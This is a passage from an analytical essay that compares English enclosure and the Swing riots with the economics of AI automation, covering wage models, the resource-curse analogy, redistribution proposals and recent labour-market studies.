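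Enclosure seems to have strengthened the effect of machines on riots. The link between the two was stronger in districts where landowners had enclosed more common land by 1820. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, where men could find other work more easily, the effect was about a third as large as in the rest. This fits the idea that labourers with worse alternatives suffer more when employers need them less. Caprettini and Voth call both results suggestive, since they could not use the soil method for them. The enclosure figures also cover whole districts rather than single parishes, and enclosure averaged less than 3 per cent of the land.

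Other evidence suggests that enclosure was not the main grievance. The heavily enclosed Midlands stayed mostly quiet, and the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé listed 1,475 incidents but linked only three directly to enclosure. That count probably understates enclosure's influence, since labourers who had lost a common decades earlier might well have complained about wages instead. But if enclosure had been a leading cause, there would probably have been more rioting in the counties with the most Acts.

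The riots may have protected some jobs locally. In a 2017 draft, *Rage Against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth reported that farmers in the affected areas adopted new technology more slowly for decades. They left this finding out of the published version, so it is weak evidence that rioting protected jobs.

### Whether the riots helped to pass the Reform Act

In November 1830, at the height of the riots, the Whig leader Earl Grey formed a government that wanted to reform Parliament. The Whigs and their Tory opponents were both mainly parties of landowners, but the Tory leaders opposed any reform. Grey's bill took seats from small boroughs and gave them to industrial towns and the counties. It also gave the vote to borough householders with property worth £10 a year and to some of the larger tenant farmers.

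In March 1831 the bill passed a crucial vote in the Commons by 302 to 301. Grey called an election to get a larger majority, and won it. The House of Lords then rejected the bill, and it became law only in June 1832, after riots in the towns and a royal promise to create enough new lords to pass it.

Aidt and Franck examined whether the Swing riots helped Grey win the 1831 election. For each of the 244 English constituencies, they counted the riots within 10 kilometres and the seats won by Whigs and the few Radicals who supported the reform bill. They adjusted for earlier results, patronage, occupations and other local conditions. Each extra riot raised the reformers' share of seats by 0.47 percentage points.

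The reformers' average share rose from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831. Aidt and Franck calculate that the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1 per cent. That is 5.2 of the 13.7 points, or 38 per cent of the increase, though they describe it as about half.

They also used a second method, based on how the riots had spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent. Constituencies a long walk from Sevenoaks had fewer riots, presumably for reasons unrelated to support for reform. This method gave an effect about five times as large, 2.53 points per riot. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, so the riots would have added 24 points. Without them, the reformers' share would have fallen to about 33 per cent, ten points lower than in 1830. This is hard to believe, because reform was popular in many places the riots had not reached.

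In the second method, distance from Sevenoaks is also hard to separate from other differences between the south-east and the rest of the country. When Aidt and Franck control for latitude and longitude, road distance becomes too weak to estimate the size of the effect reliably, although a test designed for this problem still detects an effect.

The smaller estimate is more convincing, and it passes two checks. The riots do not predict the results of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect, which suggests that voters were responding to what they saw near home. But if the smaller estimate is right, the reformers would still have won just over half of the English seats without the riots. Aidt and Franck's conclusion that the Whigs needed the riots to win a majority therefore depends on their larger estimates.

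Aidt and Franck reached a different result for MPs in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize*, which studies the vote that the bill survived by 302 to 301. MPs for areas with rural riots were no more likely to support the bill than others in their party. Unrest in towns had some influence, while petitions and peaceful meetings had more. The two results are compatible because many MPs did not live in their constituencies, so a voter in a market town might have seen the fires himself while his MP was in London.

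### Fear of revolt and competition among the elite

One theory is that ruling groups extend the vote because they fear revolution. In the best-known version, developed by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, rulers facing a revolt could offer higher wages or more generous relief, but people would expect them to withdraw these once the danger had passed. The farmers who broke their promises about wages are an example of this problem. The vote is harder to take back, so it is a more believable concession.

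Grey said that he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution", and voters near the riots did turn towards his party. The riots thus helped more property owners get the vote, but the rioters did not get it. Aidt and Franck argue that the Whigs wanted to satisfy middle-class reformers, who might otherwise have led the poor in a revolution. Labourers could therefore frighten the people in power without gaining political power. Fear of them also helped persuade the government to set up the Royal Commission that led to the 1834 Poor Law, which made relief for labourers harsher.

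Another theory is that one part of the elite extends the vote to gain an advantage over another. The Whigs had favoured moderate reform long before the riots, partly on principle and partly because they expected the new voters to support them. MPs from counties that stood to gain seats were also more likely to back the bill. Competition within the elite therefore explains better than fear why there was a bill and why it limited the vote to people with property, though fear probably enlarged the majority behind it.

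The 1832 Reform Act raised the electorate to between 4 and 6 per cent of the population, so farm labourers had to look for other ways to be heard. Representation seems to have encouraged other political activity. Areas that gained it in 1832 sent more petitions afterwards, according to PoliSciData's summary of a study by Toke Aidt and Gabriel Leon-Ablan.

### From Tolpuddle to the vote

In 1833 labourers at Tolpuddle in Dorset formed a union after farmers cut their wages. Unions were legal by then, so the authorities prosecuted six of the men for administering a secret oath. In March 1834 a judge sentenced them to seven years' transportation. Large protests followed, mostly in the towns, and the government pardoned the men in 1836. Other labourers could still see the risk of organising in a village where the farmers, magistrates and landlords knew everyone.

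Farm labourers did not have a large national union until 1872, when Joseph Arch, a hedge-cutter and Methodist preacher from Warwickshire, helped found the National Agricultural Labourers' Union. It campaigned for the vote as well as higher wages, and had more than 80,000 members within two years. In 1874 farmers in the eastern counties refused to employ union members. The dispute lasted months and used up much of the union's money, and membership soon fell sharply.

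Parliament had given the vote to many working men in the boroughs in 1867. The Reform Act of 1884 applied similar rules to the counties, so most labourers with their own households could now vote. Farm servants who lived with their employers, and grown sons who lived with their parents, generally could not. A labourer who was 20 during the Swing riots would have been 74 when the Act passed. In 1885 Arch won a seat in Norfolk.

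Competition between the parties explains the 1884 reform better than fear of a spontaneous revolt. Aidt and Franck note that Liberal and Radical politicians organised that year's disturbances to put pressure on their own Whig allies. The Liberals expected to gain from the labourers' votes. The Conservatives used their strength in the Lords to delay the bill until the party leaders agreed on new constituency boundaries. The union had helped by showing that labourers wanted the vote and could organise, although it was much weaker by 1884 than ten years earlier.

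### Whether independence and voice went together

Economic independence and political voice were most closely connected for small landowners. Land gave them a say in the manor court, a vote in the vestry and sometimes a vote for Parliament, so those who sold their land after enclosure could lose all three. This part of the warning is sound, though it applies to a minority of villagers.

It fits most labourers less well. Few had much land or formal influence to lose, and those in the south-east came to depend on farmers for relief although their areas had few enclosure Acts. They gained the vote in 1884 without getting the commons back. So people can recover a political voice while still depending on wages, but these labourers had help from parties that wanted their support. They had also rioted in 1830 despite their dependence. The rioting showed how few other options they had, and the army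 could suppress it even though farmers and the state still needed their labour.

Many commoners already had little political voice before enclosure, which helps to explain why they lost the land. Newcastle's freemen had the means to defend their moor, while the landless petitioners of Burton Latimer lost their wold.

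## Whether the recovery of English workers would repeat under AI

English workers eventually recovered from the stagnant wages of the early nineteenth century, though they did not get the commons back. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent and the average real wage by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, on the figures Allen uses, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent. By 1900 labour's share of national income had returned to about 60 per cent, its level in the late eighteenth century. Whether workers could expect a similar recovery after AI took over much of their work depends on what caused the English one.

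### What restored workers' position after about 1840

Industrial demand for labour was probably the main cause of the recovery. Allen's explanation, that capital finally caught up with the new technology, works because every new mill or railway needed people to run it. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, adds that demand for workers kept growing because manufacturers invented new goods and had an expanding empire to sell them to. High wages encouraged employers to buy labour-saving machines, but sales grew so much that manufacturing employment still rose for about a century, apart from slumps. Farming's share of the workforce fell from 36 per cent in 1801 to less than a tenth by 1901.

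New industries would help workers again only if those industries needed people. Optimists point out that past inventions always created jobs nobody had foreseen. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reply that a new job is usually a new combination of old tasks. Their example is prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI systems. It consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people could do long before the job existed. If AI can do every task in a new job, it can do the job.

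Migration gave labourers a fallback that did not depend on land. A man in a low-wage village could move to a northern town, or to North America or Australia, and those who stayed became harder to replace. Overseas settlement also lowered the price of bread after 1870 by supplying American grain. AI would leave fewer places to go, since a company can run the same software in every country. Workers could move to countries or occupations that adopt AI later, but this would only delay its effects on them.

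Unions cannot explain the start of the recovery, because few workers belonged to one in the 1840s, and even in 1900 only about one in eight did. Unions were more useful for shortening hours, resisting wage cuts and getting working men into Parliament. A strike works by stopping production, but when farmers in the eastern counties locked out Joseph Arch's union in 1874, they still got the harvest in, partly with machines and non-union men.

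The government's need for workers' taxes also had little effect on its own, and its need for soldiers came too late to start the recovery. Around 1840 the Treasury raised most of its revenue from duties on goods such as tea, sugar, tobacco and malt for brewing. Working people paid these duties for decades without the vote, so a state can depend on people's money and still ignore them. The army relied on volunteers until 1916. Many recruits for the Boer War, which ended in 1902, were in poor health. This alarmed politicians and helped bring about free school meals in 1906, but real wages had been rising for sixty years by then.

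So industry's need for workers came first, and it strengthened the other three causes. Migrants needed jobs to go to, strikers needed employers who could not manage without them, and better-paid workers could afford union dues. If AI removed the need for workers, the other three causes might not last long.

### Wages that rise and then collapse

Economists have tried to work out what happens to wages as machines take over more tasks. Korinek and Suh's 2024 model became a common starting point. They assume that producing anything requires many tasks and that doing more of one is a poor substitute for another. In their model, people can do every task, while machines can do only those automated so far. They call AI that can do all of them artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

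Suppose an economy has one unit of labour and ten units of capital, and let *s* be the share of tasks that machines can do. With one common setting for how well tasks substitute for each other, Korinek and Suh's formula for output is 1 / (*s*²/10 + (1 − *s*)²), and the wage is (output × (1 − *s*))². Both formulas hold until machines can do 91 per cent of tasks. The last column of the table uses the same output formula to show how much output would fall if one worker in ten stopped working.

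| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share | Output lost if one worker in ten stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% | 9% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% | 7% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% | 4% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% | 1% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% | 1% |

Wages rise at first because machines free people to do the tasks that only people can do, where workers are scarce. Once machines can do about 70 per cent of tasks, too many people compete for the rest, and each further advance lowers wages even though output keeps growing. At 91 per cent, workers are so plentiful that some return to tasks machines can also do, and everyone's wage equals the cost of using a machine for the same work.

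The last column is a rough measure of bargaining power, since it shows what everyone else would lose if some workers refused to work. It falls from the start, even as the wage more than quadruples, so workers lose power before they lose pay. The wage then loses three-quarters of its value between 70 and 90 per cent, so workers who waited for their pay to fall before organising would have little time left. Nobody in the model bargains, because employers compete for workers and pay them what they add. As long as any essential task needed people, a strike by everyone would stop production completely, making it far more powerful than the column suggests. Once machines could do every task, it would reduce output by only 9 per cent.

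In the table the amount of capital stays fixed. Korinek and Suh also let it grow, which raises wages as long as some tasks need people. Wages then depend on the relative speeds of automation and investment. With their illustrative settings, if the supply of human tasks shrinks but never runs out, wages grow fastest when machines take over 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18 per cent, investment cannot keep up and wages fall to the machine's level.

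One of their simulations resembles Engels' pause. AI takes over a large share of tasks within a few years and wages collapse, but a long tail of tasks remains that only people can do, or that society reserves for them. Investment catches up, and wages begin to rise again around the ninth year. In two other simulations, machines can do every task, after 20 years in one and after 5 in the other. Wages collapse before that point (after about three years in the faster case) and never recover, even though output later grows by 18 per cent a year. The English recovery therefore repeats in this model only if automation stops short of the last tasks or approaches them slowly enough.

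Land makes the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh add to their model a resource that nobody can produce more of, such as land or minerals, and give it a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even with slow automation. People can keep wages up by reserving enough jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, reaches a less gloomy result about wages and a similar one about influence. He assumes that AI can eventually do all work but that computing power, though growing, is always limited. A person who does a job saves the computing power it would otherwise need, so people still earn something. But wages stop growing while output keeps rising, so labour's share of output falls towards zero. In his summary, "if tomorrow half the population stopped working, no one would notice."

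Restrepo also proves that total wages end up no lower than they would have been without AI. He argues that some people could always set up a zone without AI and carry on as before, so the AI economy has to pay them at least as much as they would earn there. Like the village common, this zone gives people an alternative that employers must match. The proof holds only if people in the zone can get the land, energy and materials they need, and Restrepo accepts that it fails if the AI economy also uses a scarce resource that workers depend on. Enclosing such resources would remove both the alternative and the wage floor.

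Even where the proof holds, the floor may be low. Restrepo compares the end of the process with an economy that has no computing power, whereas people today already earn more because of machines. In the table, the wage ends at 1.0, where it started, but a worker who had earlier earned 4.7 would be much worse off. The floor also applies to the total, so some groups can lose while others gain.

The transition depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, Restrepo expects gradual change and rising total wages. If the limit is what AI systems can do, each breakthrough can put a group out of work almost immediately, while people whose work is automated last earn extraordinary wages for a time.

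Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study how businesses also depend on workers' savings to help pay for new machines. "Breakaway" is their term for the point at which the owners of capital and AI earn and save enough to finance further automation themselves. An investor who expects wages to shrink may rely less on workers' savings while they are still useful, so workers can lose this source of influence early too. But in Allen's account of Britain, profits paid for nearly all the investment, and workers recovered because businesses needed them to work with the machines. It would therefore matter much less if businesses stopped needing workers' savings than if they stopped needing their labour.

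Edhan and Hellman also find that average pay in the remaining jobs can hold steady or rise while total pay falls. If 40 jobs paying £36,000 each replaced 100 jobs paying £30,000 each, average pay would rise by 20 per cent, but total pay would fall by more than half. Anyone who tracked only the pay of people with jobs would miss that fall.

### Rising pay from a shrinking share

Wages can rise even when labour's share of output falls. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share. If output per worker rises from 100 to 130 while the share falls from 60 to 50 per cent, the average wage rises from 60 to 65.

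Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that automation can raise wages in rich countries by lowering labour's share of income. They prove that in a competitive economy, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. If the actual share is above that level, automation that lowers it will raise wages. They estimate that the share was above that level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, and that the falling share accounted for about 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019.

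The proof is sound, but the estimate is less reliable. Autor and Kausik's formula compares capital in dollars with labour in hours, and whether swapping a unit of one for a unit of the other raises output depends on the size of the units. Measuring capital in thousands of dollars could change or even reverse the answer. The result also depends on why labour's share fell. Autor and Kausik say that if employers gained a larger share by using market power over workers, wages would fall directly, with no gain in output to make up for it.

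*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) has a similar result. In its model, when AI can replace labour fairly easily but not too easily, it raises the wage while reducing labour's share, because output grows faster than the wage.

These findings make it harder to dismiss concerns about AI by pointing to rising pay. In the table, wages rise and labour's share falls as automation increases from zero to 70 per cent, and one could not tell from the wage figures what comes next. But the findings also count against treating a lower labour share as proof of harm. Workers are better off with 65 per cent of a much larger output than with all of a small one, at least while others still need their work. Autor and Kausik themselves worry about politics, because few people own much capital and those who do may come to dominate governments.

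### What happens in states that live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments funded by AI would neglect citizens they do not need, and oil states give some evidence on whether governments do this. Countries rich in natural resources tend to have slower growth, more poverty and less democracy than one would expect, a pattern economists and political scientists call the resource curse. In 2025 this inspired an argument, known as the intelligence curse, that once AI does most of the work, companies will have no reason to pay people, and governments that tax AI companies will have no financial reason to educate people or keep them healthy. This curse could be stronger than oil's, because oil runs out and oil states still need workers, officials and guards, while AI could do those jobs too.

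Critics object to comparing an AI model to an oil field because rivals can build a better or cheaper model, so its owner has to keep investing and cannot simply collect the income. This makes enormous profits for AI companies less certain, but it does not help workers much, since competition between AI companies also makes workers cheaper to replace. Whoever owns the scarcer things that AI needs, such as land, electricity or chips, might collect the income instead.

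Peru offers a historical contrast with Britain that supports the argument. In the mid-nineteenth century, its government relied largely on sales of guano, the seabird droppings that European farmers used as fertiliser. The sociologist Miguel Centeno found that Latin American governments generally paid for their wars by borrowing or by selling a commodity, whereas European governments had learned to tax their people. He also found that guano money held back the development of the Peruvian state.

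Modern oil states vary widely in how much their people benefit from oil money. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 a person each year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made the comparison, think that rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a rebellion.

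Eibl and Hertog's explanation implies that a government may look after people it does not need if it fears them. This is only slightly reassuring, because English magistrates became less generous as their fear of riots faded, and automated policing could remove a government's fear altogether.

Norway, which Autor and Kausik also mention, is the best-known counterexample. It put its oil revenue into a national fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen. Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials and a free press for decades before it found oil. A 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti suggests this order matters, because most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

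Countries that rely on natural resources to a similar degree can fare very differently. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its government revenue from oil and the Democratic Republic of the Congo about a third from mining, yet nearly three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. At this level of dependence, the quality of government seems to matter more than the source of its revenue.

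Norway is weaker evidence about what happens when a state hardly needs its people. About 70 per cent of its revenue comes from sources other than oil and gas, much of it from taxes on people's work and spending, and it needs Norwegians to run its schools, hospitals and oil platforms. Norway shows that a democracy can share a windfall fairly while it still depends on its citizens, but no country has yet tried to do so without depending on them.

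### Votes, transfers, ownership and delay

The simplest reply to the intelligence curse is that people in democracies already have votes and courts, which most English commoners lacked. This is a large advantage, because voters today only need to keep the political power that labourers in the 1790s still had to win. Masi and Ricciuti's finding also suggests that established democracies can withstand a sudden windfall. Courts, though, protect rights that people already have. They might stop a government from taking someone's house, but few legal systems give anyone a right to a job, so a person could lose a career to AI and have no legal case.

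Voters could also pass laws to share the gains before they need them. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, survey the proposals, which range from taxes on robots, land and AI output to a state-issued allowance of computing power. They argue that once AI can do all essential work, most income will go to the owners of the equipment it runs on, such as chips and robots, so only policies that share this income can have much lasting effect on inequality. They favour either a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) funded by taxes on capital, or universal basic capital, which would give everyone a stake in the equipment.

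The table shows why the tax has to fall on capital. At the end of the path, wages total 1.0 and capital earns 10, so a 37 per cent tax would raise 0.37 from wages but 3.7 from capital income. Shared equally, the 3.7 would bring a person with no capital back to 4.7, the highest wage on the path. This assumes that owners do not invest less or move their capital abroad. The tax would also not work in a country whose AI systems belonged mostly to foreigners it could not tax. Growiec and colleagues point out that it makes no difference to the people of such a country whether the income goes to foreign owners or to AI systems acting for themselves.

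Paying for a basic income may therefore be easier than making sure it lasts. English labourers on winter relief depended on the farmers who had laid them off, and Parliament made relief harsher in 1834. Until 1918, a man could lose his vote for taking poor relief. People living on payments from an AI-funded state might be in a similar position, particularly if the government could cut the payments without loss to itself.

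How much this worry applies depends on the rules for the payment. In 1908 Parliament introduced an old-age pension that people collected at the post office instead of from the poor-law authorities, and receiving it did not disqualify them from voting. A universal payment is also harder to cut than relief for a poor minority, since cutting it would anger most voters. A basic income would be more like the pension than like winter relief as long as elections still decided who governed.

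Owning capital could give people a more secure fallback, because a shareholder does not need an official's approval to receive a dividend. But most people own very little capital. Growiec and colleagues cite Gini coefficients for the United States of 0.42 for incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for all wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies. Ownership of new technology companies is even more concentrated.

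Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. English history shows how people can lose such a share. Many cottagers who received a plot at enclosure soon sold it, and the rector and churchwardens came to control the land set aside for the poor at Burton Latimer. A stake that people controlled themselves and could not sell would be harder to lose. Even then, its relative value might eventually fall, as the decline of the landed aristocracy suggests.

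The last reply is that AI will change society more slowly than its abilities improve. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of change will depend on people and organisations. If AI finds new drugs faster, for instance, those drugs will still need years of clinical trials. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Kapoor and Narayanan published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, and argues that adoption can lag decades behind invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. If that gap lasts, people would keep a long tail of work, as in the simulation where wages recover.

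Slower adoption would help workers in Korinek and Suh's model too, because it gives investment time to catch up, although the country gives up a growing amount of output. But time helps only if people use it. Parliamentary enclosure took several generations, and for most of that period commoners in one parish could watch what was happening in the next, but few could do anything about it. Kapoor and colleagues do not claim that delay is enough, and they also call for serious institutional reform. Workers would keep some bargaining power for longer in a slow transition, so the best time to secure a share of capital would be while their wages were still rising, even though the case for doing so would look weakest then.

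### Where enclosure is too mild a precedent, and where it is too harsh

Enclosure is too mild a precedent mainly because employers still wanted workers' labour afterwards, whereas AI might remove that demand. English labourers could also move to places where their work was worth more. They had decades to adjust, while Korinek and Suh's faster simulations span 5 to 20 years.

In other ways the comparison with enclosure is too pessimistic. Commoners had almost no say in the laws that took away their rights, and for most of the period they had no pensions, public schools or legal unions to fall back on. Many workers today have all of these. Population growth also held down English wages. Most rich countries now have ageing populations, so a shortage of workers could offset some of the early effects of AI.

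The gains from AI could also be far larger than those from enclosure. Enclosure raised yields in an average parish by perhaps 10 to 15 per cent, and fencing and legal costs used up part of that, so fully compensating everyone who lost would have left landowners with little. In the table, output grows elevenfold. The owners of AI could make everyone else better off than before and still keep most of the increase, which removes one of the landowners' reasons for refusing to pay but does not give the owners of AI a reason to agree.

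In the early years, while AI still leaves plenty of work for people and voters still have influence, most workers are likely to be in a better position than English commoners were. If AI later became able to do nearly everything, workers without capital or secure political rights would be in a worse position than the commoners, whose grandchildren could find work in mills.

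## Whether AI is shifting property and bargaining power before wages today

By late 2026, AI had spread far enough for researchers to check whether property and bargaining power are shifting before wages do, as the warning drawn from enclosure predicts.

### Shared knowledge as a common

AI companies train their models on text, images and code that millions of people put online, mostly without paying them. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, calls this the start of a new enclosure. The argument builds on the legal scholar Yochai Benkler's account of peer production, in which loosely organised people build something that anyone can use, such as Wikipedia, the Linux operating system or the scientific literature. These projects depend on people like Wikipedia's editors and journal referees, who check contributions and reject bad ones.

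Williams argues that AI companies get most of their models' value from these commons and give little back. The main payment so far is a settlement of about $1.5 billion between Anthropic and a group of authors, while the companies hope for revenues in the trillions.

The main objection is that copying takes nothing away. Grass eaten by one villager's cow is unavailable to another's, but a company that trains a model on Wikipedia leaves every article intact. Williams accepts that the commons are untouched in this narrow sense, but gives two answers to the objection.

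One reply is that companies are turning common wealth into private gain on an enormous scale. That may be unfair, but it does not answer the objection, because people can profit from a common without depriving anyone else. Williams points out that film-makers have done so with Sherlock Holmes.

AI also harms the people who maintain the commons. Volunteers who maintain free software now have to sort through large numbers of worthless machine-written changes. Wikipedia has banned nearly all contributions written with language models, and in October 2026 arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before publication, limited each person to two papers a month. Editors who have to keep rejecting junk may eventually give up. This is a real loss, but it is more like overgrazing than enclosure, since nobody has gained the right to keep others out. arXiv's limit is similar to a stint, the limit a manor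 court set on how many animals each commoner could graze.

*AI automation is enclosure* (Vipra, 2025) notes, however, that some website owners, including Reddit and Twitter, have restricted automated copying of their sites. Reddit also sells AI companies access to its users' posts, and the users get nothing. In the case that led to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, the judge ruled in 2025 that training on lawfully bought books needed no permission. Anthropic paid because it had also downloaded pirated copies, and it paid only for books with a registered copyright, at about $3,000 each. As at enclosure, compensation went only to people with documented property rights, not to those whose claims rested on custom.

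Nwachukwu is more concerned about who runs the platforms. Lords of the manor had duties to commoners, and in Nwachukwu's view enclosure freed the lords from those duties while leaving them in control. Facebook used to let activists and civil society groups report harmful posts directly to human reviewers. In 2025 its owner, Meta, announced that it would end its fact-checking programme and leave users to moderate each other. Nwachukwu also collected more than 565 requests to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, for sexualised images of women. xAI blocked such edits to pictures of real people only after a public outcry.

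This comparison works better than the one about copying, because a company can take away people's say in how it runs a platform. But the earlier arrangements depended on Meta's goodwill, much as gleaning depended on the farmer's after 1788. They also concern people as users, so they are weak evidence about workers' bargaining power.

### A rent on data

Vipra proposes charging AI companies a data rent to compensate people, an idea that comes from Thomas Paine's *Agrarian Justice* (1797). Paine argued that the earth originally belonged to everyone, and that a farmer owned his crops and improvements but not the ground, so landowners owed everyone else a ground rent. He wanted to collect it as a 10 per cent tax on inherited property, and to pay everyone a lump sum at 21 and a yearly pension from 50.

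Vipra argues that AI encloses people's ability to earn a living by thinking. If AI does intellectual work more cheaply, people can still think, but nobody will pay them for it. This avoids the objection about copying, because a person and a machine can compete for the same customer even if they can share the same idea. But it stretches the meaning of enclosure. Handloom weavers also lost the market for their skill, although nobody had changed the property rules. The people Vipra describes would lose income and something to fall back on, which could happen without any enclosure of information.

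Under the proposal, companies would pay for each gigabyte of training data, even in years when they made no profit. The money would go into a fund that could be spent only on a basic income. Vipra prefers to charge for data rather than computing power because nearly everyone contributes data, whereas a few firms and countries produce the chips. Officials could estimate the amount of data a company had used based on the computing power used in training. Vipra admits that data is only a rough stand-in for what people lose, and that setting the rate would be difficult.

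A charge on training text would be a difficult way to fund payments to every American. Suppose companies train ten large models a year, each on 60,000 gigabytes of text. Paying 340 million Americans $1,000 each would cost $340 billion, so the charge would have to be about $567,000 a gigabyte. At that price companies would try to use less data, train abroad, or use text that other models had written. The charge would also be the same whether a model replaced a thousand workers or ten million.

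*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) proposes taxing the people who gain from AI. In its model, the wages of workers whom AI can replace fall as AI gets cheaper, even though total output rises. The wages of workers who help build AI rise faster than output, so taxing these workers can compensate those who lose. If one company had a monopoly on AI, a tax on its profits could eventually pay for all the compensation, but those profits would be too small at first. A data rent would avoid this problem, but a tax on gains is easier to match to the size of the losses.

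### Hiring and pay in exposed jobs

The best evidence on bargaining power comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow a fixed set of firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million workers. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how many of a job's tasks current systems could help with or do.

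Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

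Employers created this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Pay hardly changed. Among people of all ages who stayed with the same employer, base pay after inflation grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs. Young people's starting pay showed no clear link to exposure. Base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, so these figures may miss some of the change in pay.

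This looks like the order in the warning, with jobs becoming harder to get before pay falls. Brynjolfsson and colleagues are careful not to say that AI caused it. Exposed jobs tend to need a degree, and comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates shrinks the gap between the most and least exposed jobs from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample, the gap shrinks from 19 points to 6, which could be due to chance. But adjusting for education may remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks.

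Exposed jobs also boomed during the pandemic. Their relative position has fallen about 30 points from its 2020 peak, but 13 of those points only reversed the boom. The other 17 are harder to explain that way. Caution is also warranted because, between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points, and possibly zero, in a large government survey.

Other studies find a similar pattern or no effect. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people in France fell more in exposed occupations, while fewer contracts ended. Firms that used AI heavily employed about as many people as other firms. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) reports no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers but some signs of slower hiring of the young. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*,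 Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that unemployment among recent graduates in the United States had not risen noticeably by the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees, even when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

This result is good evidence against mass unemployment among graduates, but weaker evidence that they have kept their bargaining power, because someone who trained as a programmer and now works in a shop still counts as employed. The fall in the number of people leaving their jobs is not entirely reassuring either, since they may be safer from dismissal or may have nowhere better to go. Separate counts of resignations and dismissals would be needed to distinguish these explanations.

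Two studies suggest that wage growth slowed first. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It reports a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth after 2023 in occupations that used AI heavily, and no detectable loss of jobs. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) also finds slower wage growth in exposed occupations and no clear change in employment. If these findings are right, either the warning that property and bargaining power shift before wages is wrong about the order, or the delay was too short to give workers much notice.

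Both results are doubtful. Edlich and Slok find the largest effect among service workers, at 24.3 per cent, and none among top earners, although many of the most exposed jobs are well paid. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, a one-unit rise in the exposure score is associated with wage growth 6.5 percentage points lower, but the same calculation for 2015 to 2019, before these AI systems existed, gives a gap of 3.9 points. The payroll data follow individual workers and are better suited to the question, so the evidence that hiring changes before pay is stronger, at least for young workers.

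Labour's share of income is even less useful for timing the change. Statisticians calculate it for industries and whole economies, not for occupations. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated it at 53.8 per cent of nonfarm business output for the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. The share was above 60 per cent in 2000, and most of the fall since then came before 2012, long before ChatGPT was released.

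### Call centres and freelance work

Call centres are one of the clearest cases of falling demand. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) puts worldwide employment 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. It has fallen year on year for eight straight quarters, after rising in every earlier quarter since 2009. The fall began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in line with other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or declined while other office jobs kept growing.

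Workers' fallback in this case is the next job they can get. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8 per cent of call-centre workers who moved to other jobs went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. So most call-centre workers have a poor fallback, but showing that it has got worse would require a comparison with people who left before 2023.

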